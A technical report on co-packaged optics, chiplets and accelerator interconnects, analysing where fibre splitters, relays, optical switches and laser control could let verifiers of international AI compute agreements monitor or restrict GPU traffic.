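Nvidia announced its first CPO switches in March 2025. The Quantum-X Photonics switches use InfiniBand, and Nvidia planned to sell them from early 2026. Spectrum-X Photonics is the Ethernet version, with up to 512 ports of 800 Gb/s. According to Photonics Online's *NVIDIA Unveils Next-Gen CPO Prototype With Optics On Silicon Interposer*, Spectrum-X Photonics entered full production in May 2026, with CoreWeave, Lambda and Oracle among the early customers. Broadcom had already shipped CPO switches, in very small numbers.

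The largest known installation is Lambda's. On 16 November 2026, the company announced that Nvidia's photonic switches connect more than 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs at its campus in Quebec. Photonics Online's *Lambda Announces World's First Large-Scale CPO Deployment Of NVIDIA Photonics Switches* reports that throughput matched that of pluggable optics, while latency was 3.8% lower within a rack and 10.1% lower across a pod, the largest group tested. The optics ran at a median of 36°C, against 51°C for pluggable modules. Lambda links the lower temperature to "up to 15x higher reliability", but the announcement contains no failure counts.

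None of this changes the GPUs. It also doesn't remove every transceiver from the scale-out network, because each link between a server and a switch also ends at the server's network card. Nvidia's *800Gbps XDR (200G-PAM4) Transceivers, Copper Cables, and Fiber Parts List* includes an 800 Gb/s pluggable transceiver for the ConnectX-8 cards in GB300 systems, which use the same generation of GPU that Lambda installed. In the caption to a video of the Q3450 switch, Nvidia describes GB300 racks connected through ConnectX-8 cards and pluggable optical modules.

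In a cluster of Lambda's size, CPO on the switches would leave pluggable transceivers at a quarter of the link ends. A two-layer network of 144-port switches can connect at most 10,368 GPUs. It needs 144 switches in the lower layer, each with 72 ports for GPUs and 72 for the upper layer, and 72 switches in the upper layer, for a total of 216. Lambda's planning figures also give 216 switches for 10,368 GPUs. With pluggable optics throughout, the network would have transceivers at 41,472 link ends. CPO removes them from the 31,104 ends at switches and leaves them at the other 10,368, one for each GPU's network card.

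Lambda also writes that CPO eliminates transceivers "entirely", giving the example of a data centre with 128,000 GPUs and about 655,000 modules, or about five per GPU. A three-layer network has six link ends per GPU, five of them on switches, so the claim appears to cover only the switch ends.

The card end of the link is the better one to keep for a guarantee processor, because all of a GPU's scale-out traffic passes through it. The transceiver there plugs in from outside, so it may also be easier to replace than the card, which Nvidia does not let customers change on Vera Rubin. A modified transceiver would still need the keys to any encrypted traffic, and NVLink traffic would still bypass it.

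Links between switches become harder to monitor because they no longer have a transceiver at either end. The modified copper cable that might have tapped a link between a server and a nearby switch would not work either, because the CPO switch's data ports accept only fibre. According to Nvidia's manual, every switch in this family also has a separate pluggable port for network management software, which is easy to overlook and which a verifier would also have to check.

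### Reliability, repair and cost

Despite the power savings, Patel and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship only 10,000 to 15,000 CPO switches in 2026. Networking accounts for about 9% of a large cluster's power, so replacing the transceivers in a three-layer network saves only 2% of the total, and total cost falls by about 3%. If larger switches let the operator drop from three layers to two, the savings rise to 4% of power and 7% of cost.

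Much of the saving in parts may go to the switch maker. Patel and colleagues estimate that the optical engines and lasers for one Q3450 cost $35,000 to $40,000, about half the cost of the $72,000 of transceivers they replace. If the switch maker took a 60% gross margin, the buyer would pay $80,000 to $90,000 for them. Customers can make many transceiver suppliers compete on price, but only a few companies make switches.

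The best public reliability data come from Meta, which tested 15 of Broadcom's CPO switches for the equivalent of about 325 days. Meta found an average of 2.6 million device-hours between failures, compared with 0.5 to 1 million for similar pluggable transceivers. That is good evidence that CPO can be more reliable, at least in a laboratory. Patel and colleagues want to see results from thousands of switches in working data centres, where temperatures vary more and dust gets into connectors.

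A failed transceiver disables one or two ports until someone replaces it, but an unrepairable failure in co-packaged optics can disable 64 ports of 800 Gb/s each. Meta's rate of such failures was just 0.06%. An optical engine in an accelerator package would also put the accelerator and its expensive memory at risk.

Nvidia began with switches because of these concerns. In March 2025, Huang said CPO was not yet reliable enough for the company's GPUs, according to siliconindia's *Power-saving optical chip tech will need to wait for wider use*. Patel and colleagues describe the scale-out switches as a way to build up suppliers and collect data before entering the much larger scale-up market.

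Manufacturing is difficult too. The package for one of Nvidia's Ethernet switches measures 110 by 110 mm, compared with 70 by 76 mm for Blackwell, and must hold 36 working optical engines. According to Coinlive, SemiAnalysis forecasts that large-scale CPO production could slip to 2028 or 2029 because of problems with yield, integration and cost, and that some near-packaged projects may speed up. That would keep detachable engines in use for longer.

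### The limits of copper

Scale-up links give accelerator makers a much stronger reason to adopt optics. Patel and colleagues put the limit for copper scale-up links at two metres, so copper can connect accelerators across one or two racks at most. A larger scale-up domain lets more accelerators share memory and exchange data at full speed. Nvidia's move from 8 GPUs per domain to 72 brought large performance gains, and its competitors are now building similar systems.

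Without optics, the only way to enlarge the domain is to pack more GPUs into the same space. Nvidia's next rack design, Kyber, holds 144 GPU packages. This density makes power delivery, cooling and assembly harder.

Copper links are also approaching their speed limit. Between the first and fifth versions of NVLink, the number of lanes per GPU rose only from 32 to 36, while the speed of each lane increased tenfold, to 200 Gb/s. Vera Rubin doubled the traffic on each pair of wires by sending data both ways at once. The next doubling would need about 448 Gb/s in a single direction, and Patel and colleagues doubt that such a signal can travel more than a few centimetres unaided.

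Pluggable transceivers would extend the reach, but they use too much power. At the NVLink speed Nvidia first announced for Rubin, 1.8 TB/s in each direction, each GPU would need eighteen 800 Gb/s transceivers. At 16 W each, they would draw 288 W per GPU. The switches would need as many transceivers as the GPUs, bringing the total to about 41 kW per rack. CPO would use 4 to 5 W for the same bandwidth as one transceiver, cutting the total to 10 to 13 kW.

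### Optics in scale-up switches

In March 2026, Nvidia announced its first scale-up system with optics, the Rubin Ultra NVL576, which would join eight racks of 72 GPUs each. Patel and colleagues expected it to use copper between the GPUs and NVLink switches in each rack, and CPO on the switches for links between racks. They thought Nvidia would build only a few, for testing.

In July, SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia had postponed the Kyber rack by more than a year, to 2028. The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year* reports that manufacturers were struggling to produce the midplane, a large circuit board that connects the parts of the rack. It adds that Nvidia had cancelled the most powerful version of Rubin Ultra and that the NVLink switch with CPO would not arrive until Feynman, the next GPU generation. Nvidia had also dropped a stopgap that placed two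 existing racks back to back, after what James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, describes as customer pushback.

NVL576 depends on that switch. The Next Web's *Nvidia's Kyber AI rack slips to 2028* concludes that the system will probably be late too, or limited to tiny volumes. The first large scale-up system with optics may therefore be the Feynman NVL1152, which joins eight Kyber racks. Feynman is due in 2028, but problems with the Kyber midplane could delay NVL1152 as well.

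Kyber would also make copper harder to tap. Lockwood describes a prototype in which a midplane with about 10,000 pins on each side replaces the cables of the current racks. With no cable to swap for a modified one, a device would have to fit between a blade and the midplane, in a rack that Nvidia has designed to be as dense as possible. The prototype's scale-out links still end in transceivers at the front of each blade.

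If copper remains inside the racks, CPO in the NVLink switch doesn't change the GPU's link endings, but it does change what a secure enclosure has to contain. A rack-sized enclosure is enough for an NVL72, but in NVL1152, scale-up traffic leaves every rack by fibre. The enclosure would have to surround all eight racks, or guarantee processors would have to cover the fibres between them. Those fibres are at least physically accessible, unlike the wiring of a Kyber midplane.

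### Optics in the accelerator package

If a GPU's own scale-up links became optical, the copper connectors behind each compute tray would disappear, leaving nowhere to insert a retimer. The links would leave the package as fibre, and the remaining electrical segment would be a short link inside it, between the compute die and the optical engine.

Nobody outside Nvidia knows whether this will happen with Feynman, and the company's statements differ. According to Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026) of the March keynote, Huang said that Feynman would have a Kyber system with copper scale-up and another with CPO scale-up. The next day, he told financial analysts that NVL1152 would be "all CPO", which, read literally, means optics from the GPU to the switch as well as between racks. But in its technical blog, Nvidia mentioned optical links only for "rack-to-rack scale-up".

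Patel and colleagues, who report both statements, expected Nvidia to use copper from the GPU to the switch and CPO between racks, which they described as its working plan in March. An optical engine would offer more bandwidth than copper, but they thought manufacturing problems, cost and reliability ruled it out for Feynman's GPUs. They warned that the plan could easily change.

Other analysts read the plans differently. Counterpoint Research's *From Blackwell to Feynman* describes Feynman as a GPU with silicon photonics in its own package. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Fast-Forwarded Co-Packaged Optics Five Years Ahead of Schedule* cites a Japanese report that Nvidia brought CPO forward from 2033 to 2028, starting with Feynman GPUs.

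Later statements favour copper but do not settle the matter. CEOInterviews' *Jensen Huang on technology transition* (2026) records Huang's advice at the Computex trade fair in mid-2026 to use copper for scale-up "as long as you can", then optics for larger domains. The July report concerned a CPO version of the NVLink switch, not of the GPU. In October, Photonics Online still described NVL1152 as eight racks joined by optical links. These statements are all consistent with a GPU that has copper link endings in 2028. That seems the more likely outcome, since CPO has repeatedly arrived later than its supporters hoped.

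Patel and colleagues believe that Amazon's Trainium 4 accelerator will ship with scale-up CPO from Celestial AI, which expected its sales to reach an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of 2028. Celestial's design puts modulators in an interposer beneath the accelerator die. If Amazon uses that version, Trainium 4 could have optical link endings inside its package before any Nvidia GPU does. Broadcom also plans to use TSMC's optical engines in the accelerators it designs for customers.

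AMD's plans are less clear. The Decoder lists AMD's MI500X among the products that could benefit from Nvidia's delays, but does not specify whether its scale-up links will use copper or fibre.

*Scaling Inference Prefill with High Radix Photonic Interconnects* (Madhavan, 2026) describes an existing design from Lightmatter, an optics company, for an accelerator package with two optical engines and a combined bandwidth of 112 Tb/s, or 14 TB/s. Counting both directions, that is nearly four times the NVLink bandwidth Nvidia first announced for a Rubin GPU. To read all of this traffic, a guarantee processor would have to handle data at almost two-thirds of the GPU's memory bandwidth, as announced at the same time.

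### Optics-on-Interposer

On 13 October 2026, Nvidia researcher Nikola Nedovic presented a prototype called Optics-on-Interposer at the SEMICON West trade fair. It moves the optical engines from the organic substrate, where they sit in current CPO switches, to the silicon interposer, next to the compute dies. *Nvidia unveils optical interposer chip prototype for future AI servers* (Rojas, 2026) explains that the signals would then cross short, fine wires like those between a GPU and its HBM.

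The finer wires allow more bandwidth along each millimetre of the die's edge and use less power. ytyuted expects such designs to arrive around 2029 and to use under 5 pJ per bit, low enough to compete with short copper links. But the interposer has to be larger, which makes it more expensive and more likely to warp. The engines would also be closer to the hot compute dies.

Nvidia has not announced a product or commercial date for its OOI CPO prototype. *Nvidia unveils OOI CPO prototype for post-2028 AI needs* (Liang, 2026) presents it as a technology for after 2028.

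Moving the optical engine from the substrate to the interposer makes no difference to an external guarantee processor, because the electrical segment is inside the sealed package either way. The move would matter for a guarantee chiplet placed between the compute die and the optical engine, because the chiplet would then compete for space on the interposer, the most expensive part of the package.

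### Links and media by date

The table combines Nvidia's plans with the delays reported in July. Dates from 2027 onwards are forecasts.

| Date | System | Accelerator's scale-up link | Scale-up between racks | Scale-out link at the network card | Scale-out link at the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In use, 2025–26 | GB300 NVL72 | Copper cables | None | Pluggable | Pluggable; CPO at Lambda |
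| In use, 2026 | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Copper cables | None | Probably pluggable | Pluggable or CPO |
| 2027 | Rubin Ultra NVL72 | Copper cables | None | Probably pluggable | Pluggable or CPO |
| Planned for 2027, now doubtful | Rubin Ultra NVL576 | Copper cables | CPO in the NVLink switch | Probably pluggable | Pluggable or CPO |
| 2028, after a delay of over a year | Kyber NVL144 | Copper midplane | None | Pluggable in the prototype | Pluggable or CPO |
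| 2028 or later | Feynman NVL1152 | Disputed; probably copper | CPO | Unknown | Probably CPO |
| By late 2028, according to Patel and colleagues | Amazon Trainium 4 | CPO, possibly in the accelerator package | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| After 2028, if Nvidia adopts it | Optics-on-Interposer | Fibre, if used in a GPU | Fibre | Unknown | Unknown |

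## What can still be read or blocked on the optical fibre

Co-packaged optics leaves fewer places to insert an electrical device, but it also extends fibre to links that now run over copper, which could help a verifier. Reading a copper NVLink cable takes a device that receives the signal and sends it on again, whereas a small piece of glass can divert some of the light in a fibre and let the rest continue. In 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concluded that taps on NVLink would be very difficult to introduce, and that taps further from the chip might reveal too little. If NVLink ran over fibre, tapping it might no longer be so difficult.

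How much traffic can be read or blocked on fibre depends on which links become optical. If Feynman's GPUs keep copper links to their switches, as seems likely, the new fibres will carry only traffic between racks, and the 144 GPUs in one Kyber rack could work together without using them. nacicankaya considers secret work inside a copper-linked rack arguably the worst case for a verifier. Only optics in the accelerator package would put all of a GPU's scale-up traffic on fibre.

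### How a splitter works

The usual passive tap is a fused coupler, made by melting two fibres together side by side so that light leaks from one core into the other. The length of the join determines how much light crosses. In a 90/10 splitter, 90% of the light continues along the live link and 10% goes through a second fibre to a monitor. The splitter needs no power, adds no meaningful delay and has no software for an attacker to change.

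It also cannot block anything, because the live branch delivers the message whether or not the monitor is working.

The monitor turns its share of the light back into bits. For each message, a processor behind the monitor records the time and a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data. The prover keeps the data and must produce them if the verifier later challenges a hash. Cankaya and colleagues use such records at the edge of the data centre, where the prover must show that its declared workloads match the recorded traffic.

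The prover can also put a splitter on the fibre that carries the hashes to the verifier, recompute them, and confirm that the monitor is sending nothing else. According to nacicankaya, only the verifier then needs to trust the monitor's chip. This avoids a hard problem in the flexHEG design, which is finding a chip that rival states both trust.

### Whether the monitor gets enough light

Engineers measure optical power in dBm, or decibels relative to one milliwatt, so 0 dBm is 1 mW, +3 dBm is 2 mW and −10 dBm is 0.1 mW. A branch that receives a fraction *f* of the light loses −10 log₁₀ *f* decibels. A 90/10 splitter therefore reduces the power on the live link by 0.46 dB and leaves the monitor 10 dB below the transmitted power.

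The amount of light a monitor needs depends on the signal's speed. In *A 64-GHz Optical Receiver for 128-GBd Links*, Declercq, Moeneclaey and colleagues (2025) connected a fast amplifier chip to a germanium photodetector and tested it at 112 GBaud (112 billion symbols a second), the rate of a 200 Gb/s lane. The receiver needed at least −4.8 dBm of light, about a third of a milliwatt, to keep errors few enough for standard error correction to repair. In April 2026, nacicankaya knew of no better published result at this speed for a receiver without optical amplification. The table assumes a transmitter power of 0 to +3 dBm, which is typical of 400 Gb/s pluggable transceivers.

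| Splitter | Loss on the live link | Power at the monitor | Shortfall against −4.8 dBm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 0.46 dB | −10 to −7 dBm | 2.2 to 5.2 dB |
| 95/5 | 0.22 dB | −13 to −10 dBm | 5.2 to 8.2 dB |

Imperfections in the splitter and the two splices that join it to the link add up to 0.3 dB.

An 80/20 splitter would give the monitor more light, leaving it between 2.2 dB below what it needs and 0.8 dB above, but the live link would lose almost 1 dB. Data from Meta's working data centres show that received power varies widely from link to link, and nacicankaya expects even 0.5 dB of extra loss to cause measurably more failures across a large fleet. These are reasons to use the 95/5 splitter, which leaves the monitor with even less light.

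Using an avalanche photodiode as the detector could make up much of the difference. Each electron that the light frees knocks others loose, so the current is larger when it reaches the amplifier and the amplifier's noise matters less. nacicankaya puts the benefit at 5 to 8 dB, enough for nearly every 90/10 case in the table and some of the 95/5 cases. However, the products behind this estimate run at about half the speed, and multiplying electrons takes time, so the benefit at 112 GBaud may be smaller.

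The verifier could instead amplify the light before it reaches the detector, for example in a fibre containing bismuth. nacicankaya thinks this is probably necessary at 112 GBaud and estimates that it would cost hundreds to thousands of dollars for each link the verifier reads at one time. It is uncertain whether the amplified signal would be clean enough. The problem is much smaller at 56 GBaud, the speed of today's 400 Gb/s transceivers. The best plain receiver nacicankaya found works down to −9.7 dBm, so the light from a 90/10 tap would be between 0.3 dB too weak and 2.7 dB stronger than needed.

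### The same sum for co-packaged optics

A monitor may get more light from co-packaged links, because their lasers have to be powerful. Semiconductor Engineering's *CPO Will Dominate Scale-Up*, an opinion article that collects published figures, reports that the laser module supplies 100 to 400 mW (20 to 26 dBm) per wavelength and that about 99% of this light is lost before it reaches the far receiver.

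| Stage | Loss |
|---|---|
| Connector into the package | 1.5 dB |
| Transmitting optical engine | 8.2 to 11.2 dB |
| Connector out of the package | 1.5 dB |
| Fibre and connectors between trays | 2.5 dB |
| Connector into the receiving package | 1.5 dB |
| Receiving optical engine | 4 dB |
| Total | 19.2 to 22.2 dB |

A splitter just outside the transmitting package comes after only the first three losses. With a 100 mW laser, the fibre there carries 5.8 to 8.8 dBm, several times the output of the transceiver in the earlier calculation. The next table repeats the comparison with −4.8 dBm. Positive numbers mean the monitor receives more light than it needs.

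| Laser power per wavelength | Power in the outgoing fibre | 90/10 splitter | 95/5 splitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mW | 5.8 to 8.8 dBm | +0.6 to +3.6 dB | −2.4 to +0.6 dB |
| 200 mW | 8.8 to 11.8 dBm | +3.6 to +6.6 dB | +0.6 to +3.6 dB |
| 400 mW | 11.8 to 14.8 dBm | +6.6 to +9.6 dB | +3.6 to +6.6 dB |

On these figures, most of the shortfall becomes a margin, because the transmitter has to be strong enough to reach a live receiver through another 8 dB of losses. A monitor near the transmitter takes its share of the light before most of those losses occur.

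The margins could be wrong by a few decibels, because the article tracks average power, while receiver sensitivities refer to the difference between the brightest and darkest levels of the signal. A monitor may also lose light between the fibre and its photodetector. A loss of 4 dB, as in the article's receiving engine, would eliminate the whole margin at 100 mW. The margin may also shrink over time, because lasers are one of the most expensive parts of the link, and engineers who reduce the losses will probably use weaker lasers.

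The live link may be the tighter constraint. The 2.5 dB of loss allowed between trays has to cover the connectors on both front panels and anything in between. Four connectors at nacicankaya's typical 0.35 dB each, plus 100 m of fibre, would leave about 1.1 dB. A 90/10 splitter with its splices could use 0.76 dB of that, leaving about 0.3 dB, and a 95/5 splitter could use 0.52 dB, leaving about 0.5 dB. nacicankaya treats anything below 0.5 dB as infeasible. With only two connectors, at least 1 dB would remain with either splitter.

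Scale-out links have more room for loss. *Co-design of Silicon Microring Modulator beyond 200 Gb/s per Lane* (Huang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss in the fibre and connectors at 4 to 6 dB under current scale-out standards. CPO also uses single-mode fibre, which has a narrow core that carries light along one path. Many short links inside today's clusters use cheaper multimode fibre. nacicankaya finds passive taps mostly impractical on multimode fibre, partly because no suitable amplifier is available for the wavelength it uses.

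### A common standard for optical scale-up

In March 2026, AMD, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI founded a group to write a common specification, the Optical Compute Interconnect (OCI). According to OCI MSA's *Optical Scale-up Consortium Established to Create an Open Specification for AI Infrastructure*, the interface would let customers combine accelerators and switches from different companies. The specification covers pluggable and on-board optics as well as CPO, so a scale-up link that follows it could still end in a removable module.

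Converge Digest's *Optical Compute Interconnect v1.0 Brings NRZ + DWDM to AI Scale-Up* (2026) reports that each fibre in the first version of the interconnect carries four wavelengths in each direction, at about 53 Gb/s per wavelength, for a total of 212.5 Gb/s each way. The light switches between two levels, not four.

A monitor can read a two-level signal more easily than one with more levels. Declercq and colleagues built a receiver that could read a two-level signal at 128 GBaud, more than twice OCI's speed, with −5.9 dBm of light and almost no errors. A public specification would also let an outside company design a compatible receiver without help from the accelerator's maker, which is not possible with copper NVLink. But OCI defines only how the light carries bits. If Nvidia ran NVLink over it, a verifier would still need Nvidia's protocol to interpret the traffic.

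### Two directions and many wavelengths

Older optical links send on one fibre and receive on another. OCI puts both directions on one fibre. *Wide and Parallel Wins*, by Lightmatter's founder Harris, explains that this doubles the number of connections a given bundle can support. The two directions use different wavelengths, about 1308 to 1315 nanometres one way and 1328 to 1335 the other, so a monitor can separate them with a colour filter. Incoming light would still reach a splitter beside the accelerator after most of the losses between trays, leaving up to 2.5 dB less light for that direction. On a shared fibre, light injected into the splitter's monitor branch could also travel back to a live receiver, so the prover would want a one-way optical isolator on that branch to stop the verifier from interfering.

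Google's TPU pods are a harder case because light travels in both directions on the same fibre at the same wavelength. nacicankaya expects a tap there to need circulators, which separate light by its direction of travel and lose much of it. A four-port coupler might do some of this separation, since light travelling in opposite directions leaves it through different ports, but the pods' optical switches would still use much of the light budget. Google could replace the transceivers with ordinary two-fibre models, but it would lose the saving in switch ports that led it to share fibres. A pod can hold over 9,000 TPUs, enough to train a frontier model without sending the accelerators' intermediate results outside it.

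A single splitter copies every wavelength in a fibre, but the monitor must separate them and needs a receiver for each one it reads. Huang and colleagues expect 8 to 16 wavelengths per fibre in scale-up links, and Lightmatter already makes 16-wavelength hardware. In the design Madhavan describes, each fibre carries 1.6 Tb/s and each optical engine has 64 fibres. If the sender divides a message among several wavelengths or fibres, a monitor that reads just one would capture only fragments of it. nacicankaya lists this as an unsolved problem.

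### Sampling a bundle of fibres

At the speed of OCI's first version, a GPU with the 1.8 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth in each direction that Nvidia first announced for Rubin would need about 68 fibres. Other designs use more. Aggarwal and Chang's *Building A Production-Ready Optically Connected Rack For AI Scale-Up* describes a cluster of 1,024 accelerators from the optics company Ayar Labs and the server maker Wiwynn. Each accelerator has eight optical engines with 32 fibre cables each, which makes 256 cables per accelerator and 262,144 in the cluster.

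Splitters are cheap, and manufacturers already make hundreds of millions of them for telephone and internet companies. But fitting two splices to each of 262,144 fibres would be a lot of work, and every splice is a possible fault. It would be easier to build the splitters into equipment that the rack needs anyway. In the rack design that Semiconductor Engineering describes, fibres from the compute trays run to shuffle boxes, which separate the ribbons and route each fibre to the right switch. A verifier could ask for shuffle boxes with built-in splitters.

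No monitor could record everything in such a bundle. For the scale-out network, nacicankaya proposes putting a splitter on every link and reading a random sample:

1. The monitor branches of 256 links lead to an optical selector, which connects one of them at a time to a receiver.
2. A processor records the data passing over that link, with labels that say which job, layer and training step they belong to.
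3. The selector moves to another link, in an order that the prover cannot predict.
4. A separate verification cluster later repeats part of the declared computation and checks whether it would have produced the recorded data.

A small sample can be enough because the arrays of numbers that accelerators exchange are practically unique to one computation. If a secret job makes 1,000 separate transfers, each on one of the 256 links, and the selector picks a link at random each time, the chance of capturing at least one transfer is 1 − (255/256)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 98%. The verifier then has to recognise that the captured data do not belong to any declared job.

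For a unit of 256 Hopper GPUs, nacicankaya estimates the cost at about $25,000, or 0.2% of the unit's price. A scale-up network would cost more to cover. The Ayar Labs and Wiwynn design would need 1,024 selectors of this size, one per accelerator. Manufacturers shipped only about 10,000 optical circuit switches of all kinds in 2023, and a market forecast for 2029 is just over 50,000. nacicankaya therefore expects selectors to be one of the main bottlenecks in a worldwide rollout.

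### Encrypted light

If the accelerator encrypts data before it reaches the optical engine, a splitter on the fibre copies only ciphertext. The monitor could probably still record how much traffic crossed the link and when, but not what it contained.

As of April 2026, according to nacicankaya, Google, Amazon, AMD, Cerebras and Groq did not encrypt the links between their accelerators. Nvidia is moving towards encryption across its CPUs, GPUs and NVLink. In some systems, the server's software holds the keys, so the operator can save them and let a verification cluster decrypt the recorded traffic after the session ends. Nvidia's confidential computing is designed to prevent this by keeping the keys inside the chip. Once the keys expire, neither the operator nor the manufacturer can recover them.

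The prover and verifier could agree to leave the tapped links unencrypted, but this would weaken customers' protection against the operator. Otherwise they would need an active device that takes part in the key exchange, decrypts the traffic and re-encrypts it. Such a device would need the accelerator maker's cooperation, because the maker controls how its chips exchange keys.

### An inline relay

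An inline optical relay converts the light to an electrical signal, reads it, and sends it on with a second laser and modulator. It is the most capable device anyone could attach to a fibre, because it can hold back a message or remove part of it. It is in effect two transceivers back to back with a guarantee processor between them, so it rebuilds, outside the package, the stage that co-packaged optics removed to save power.

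Patel and colleagues estimate that an 800 Gb/s transceiver uses 16 to 17 W, so the two in a relay would use 32 to 34 W, before counting the relay's processor. A Rubin GPU has two 800 Gb/s links to the scale-out network, so relaying both would take 64 to 68 W. At the speed Nvidia first announced, its NVLink traffic would fill eighteen such links, and relaying them would take 576 to 612 W per GPU, or 41 to 44 kW per rack. If the relays used optics as efficient as Nvidia's CPO, at 4 to 5 W per 800 Gb/s, the rack total would fall to 10 to 13 kW. An OCI link would need a relay with matching optics, since a standard transceiver uses different wavelengths and signal levels.

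Relays would also add delay. The closest available figure is for a copper retimer, which adds about 60 nanoseconds. If an optical relay took as long, putting one on every fibre would add about 240 nanoseconds to a round trip between two accelerators, which passes through four relays. Converge Digest gives about 1 microsecond for a round trip across a rack over UALink. A relay that had to undo the error correction and inspect a whole message before releasing it would take longer.

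In training, thousands of accelerators often cannot continue until the slowest exchange finishes. Huang and colleagues consider even ordinary signal processors too slow and power-hungry for scale-up links. Relays look much more practical on scale-out links, where today's transceivers already contain such processors.

### Cutting routes with an optical switch

An optical circuit switch redirects light from one fibre to another, often with tiny movable mirrors, without converting it to electricity. nacicankaya considers these switches only as a way to select what to sample, but a guarantee processor that controlled one could also restrict which accelerators have an optical path to each other. For example, it could divide a pod into groups of 500 accelerators until the operator presented a licence for a larger training run.

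The switch would be a coarse gate, because it passes everything on an open route, permitted or not. Cutting the direct route between two racks would also achieve little if a third rack could still forward traffic between them. The guarantee processor would therefore have to separate whole groups of racks from each other, on both the scale-up and scale-out networks. It would still need splitters to find out what each group was computing.

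Unlike a relay, an optical switch adds almost no delay and does not need to match the speed or protocol of the link, so one installation could serve several generations of accelerators. However, it loses some light, and the 2.5 dB of loss that OCI allows between trays has to cover any optical circuit switch, which would leave less of that allowance for a splitter on the same link. Google has shown that optical switches work at scale, though it uses them to arrange its own pods and controls them itself.

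### Turning off the laser

In designs with an external laser, the package only modulates the light it receives, so whoever controls the laser could stop the package from sending anything by fibre, even if it is an accelerator package with its own optics. OCI's management features include remote control of the lasers, but they are meant for operating and maintaining the link. The idea that they could also be used to enforce a rule is an inference from how the hardware works and is not part of the standard.

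The licensing scheme that Petrie and Aarne describe relies on the accelerator's own firmware, which stops working without a fresh licence. If the laser module required the licence instead, a separate and much simpler device would do the blocking, and nobody would need to trust the accelerator's firmware. Splitters could gather the evidence needed for each licence.

However, the laser can't be used to block only forbidden messages, because it supplies the same light for permitted ones, and one module may serve several links. In the CPO switch that Lambda installed, each of the 18 laser modules serves eight ports. A package without its laser could still receive data, because incoming data arrive on light from the other end. The accelerator could also keep computing with the data in its memory and send results over any remaining copper links.

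The operator might defeat laser control by plugging in another laser. The modules are easy to replace, and a common standard would give the operator several suppliers. Laser control would therefore work only if a secure enclosure surrounded the module, the package and the fibre between them.

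## How chiplets and UCIe turn board-level links into in-package links

Accelerator makers are moving optics and other functions into the package. Some designs also put the network card there. Parts that once exchanged data across a circuit board now do so over die-to-die links, which are at most a couple of centimetres long and have no connectors. Outsiders cannot reach these links, but each one crosses a boundary between two pieces of silicon, which a single large die would not have. An industry standard called UCIe specifies how some of these links work.

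### Why makers split accelerators into several dies

The reticle limit is the largest area of silicon that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. NVIDIA describes both compute dies of the Rubin GPU as already at that limit, so a larger GPU needs more dies.

Smaller dies also waste less silicon. If defects fall at random, with *D* of them per square centimetre, a die of area *A* has no defects with probability e^(−*AD*). At an illustrative 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 45% of 8 cm² dies would be free of defects, compared with 90% of 1 cm² dies. The maker can test the small dies and package only the good ones. But assembly adds a new risk, because one bad bond can ruin a package full of working dies. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* describes AMD's strategy as a bet that it will lose less with small dies, even with this risk.

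A third reason is that different circuits suit different manufacturing processes. The newest process is expensive and scarce, and it improves arithmetic circuits more than external links. *UCIe 3.0 Specification* (Rea and Choudhary, 2025) adds that a company can reuse a die in several products without redesigning it for each new process.

AMD's current accelerator, the MI455X, illustrates all of this. AMD lists 12 logic dies and 12 memory stacks in one package:

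| Part | Number | Process | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute die | 8 | 2 nm | Arithmetic |
| Fabric and cache die | 2 | 3 nm | Connects the other parts; holds 192 MB of cache and the memory controllers |
| I/O die | 2 | 3 nm | Drives the links that leave the package |
| HBM4 stack | 12 | Memory | Holds 432 GB |

Four compute dies sit on top of each fabric die, and the I/O dies sit beside them. According to ServeTheHome, the I/O die at the back of the package drives only scale-up links, and the one at the front drives the links to the CPU and the network cards. In AMD's previous generation, the circuits for external links shared a die with the cache and the internal network.

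Meta (2026) has gone further with the MTIA 300, an accelerator it designed to train models that rank posts and recommend content. The package contains one compute chiplet, several HBM stacks and two network chiplets, which do the work of network cards.

### What has moved into the package

| Function | Nvidia Rubin | AMD MI455X | Meta MTIA 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main memory (HBM) | Inside | Inside | Inside |
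| Circuits for scale-up links | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Network card | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| CPU | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Conversion to light | Outside | Outside | Outside |

The network card matters most here because a modified card is Petrie and Aarne's leading candidate for a retrofitted interlock. The MTIA 300 has no separate card to modify, because its network controllers are on two chiplets inside the package. Each chiplet has six 800 Gb/s controllers, according to XPU.pub, giving the package 1.2 TB/s in each direction. A third party could still put a device on the cables outside, but would no longer have a card with programmable processors and direct access to the accelerator's memory. ServeTheHome reports that the larger MTIA 400 also has two network chiplets, along with a chiplet for the PCIe link to the CPU.

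Meta controls its whole system and designed the MTIA 300 for an unusual workload, so other makers may not follow its example. But Meta says the network chiplets laid the foundation for its later accelerators, which also train and run generative models.

AMD keeps the network cards outside the package, on separate boards in the tray. Each MI455X can have up to three 800 Gb/s cards. Together they carry 0.6 TB/s, counting both directions, while the scale-up links carry 3.6 TB/s over copper at the back of the rack. A guarantee processor on the cards would therefore be in the path of only about a seventh of the data that one GPU can exchange with others.

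Encryption of scale-up traffic has also moved into the package. In April 2026, nacicankaya listed AMD among the companies that did not encrypt the links between their accelerators. The MI455X has an encryption unit in its scale-up interface, which the operator can turn on. A device on the copper cables would then receive only ciphertext. If the unit is on the I/O die, as its place in the interface suggests, the data are still unencrypted when they cross from the fabric die to the I/O die. Anyone able to put a device on that link could then read the traffic more easily there than on the cables.

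Rubin still has a PCIe port that a verifier would need to check. NVIDIA says the port is sixth-generation, with up to 256 GB/s in both directions combined, whereas ServeTheHome had reported a slower fifth-generation port. At the faster speed, more data could pass unchecked if the port were not monitored.

### UCIe layer by layer

Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe) is meant to let dies from different companies work together in a package, as PCIe does for cards on a board. A group of chip companies founded the UCIe Consortium in 2022, and the consortium released version 3.0 of the standard in August 2025. The standard has three layers and a separate slow channel.

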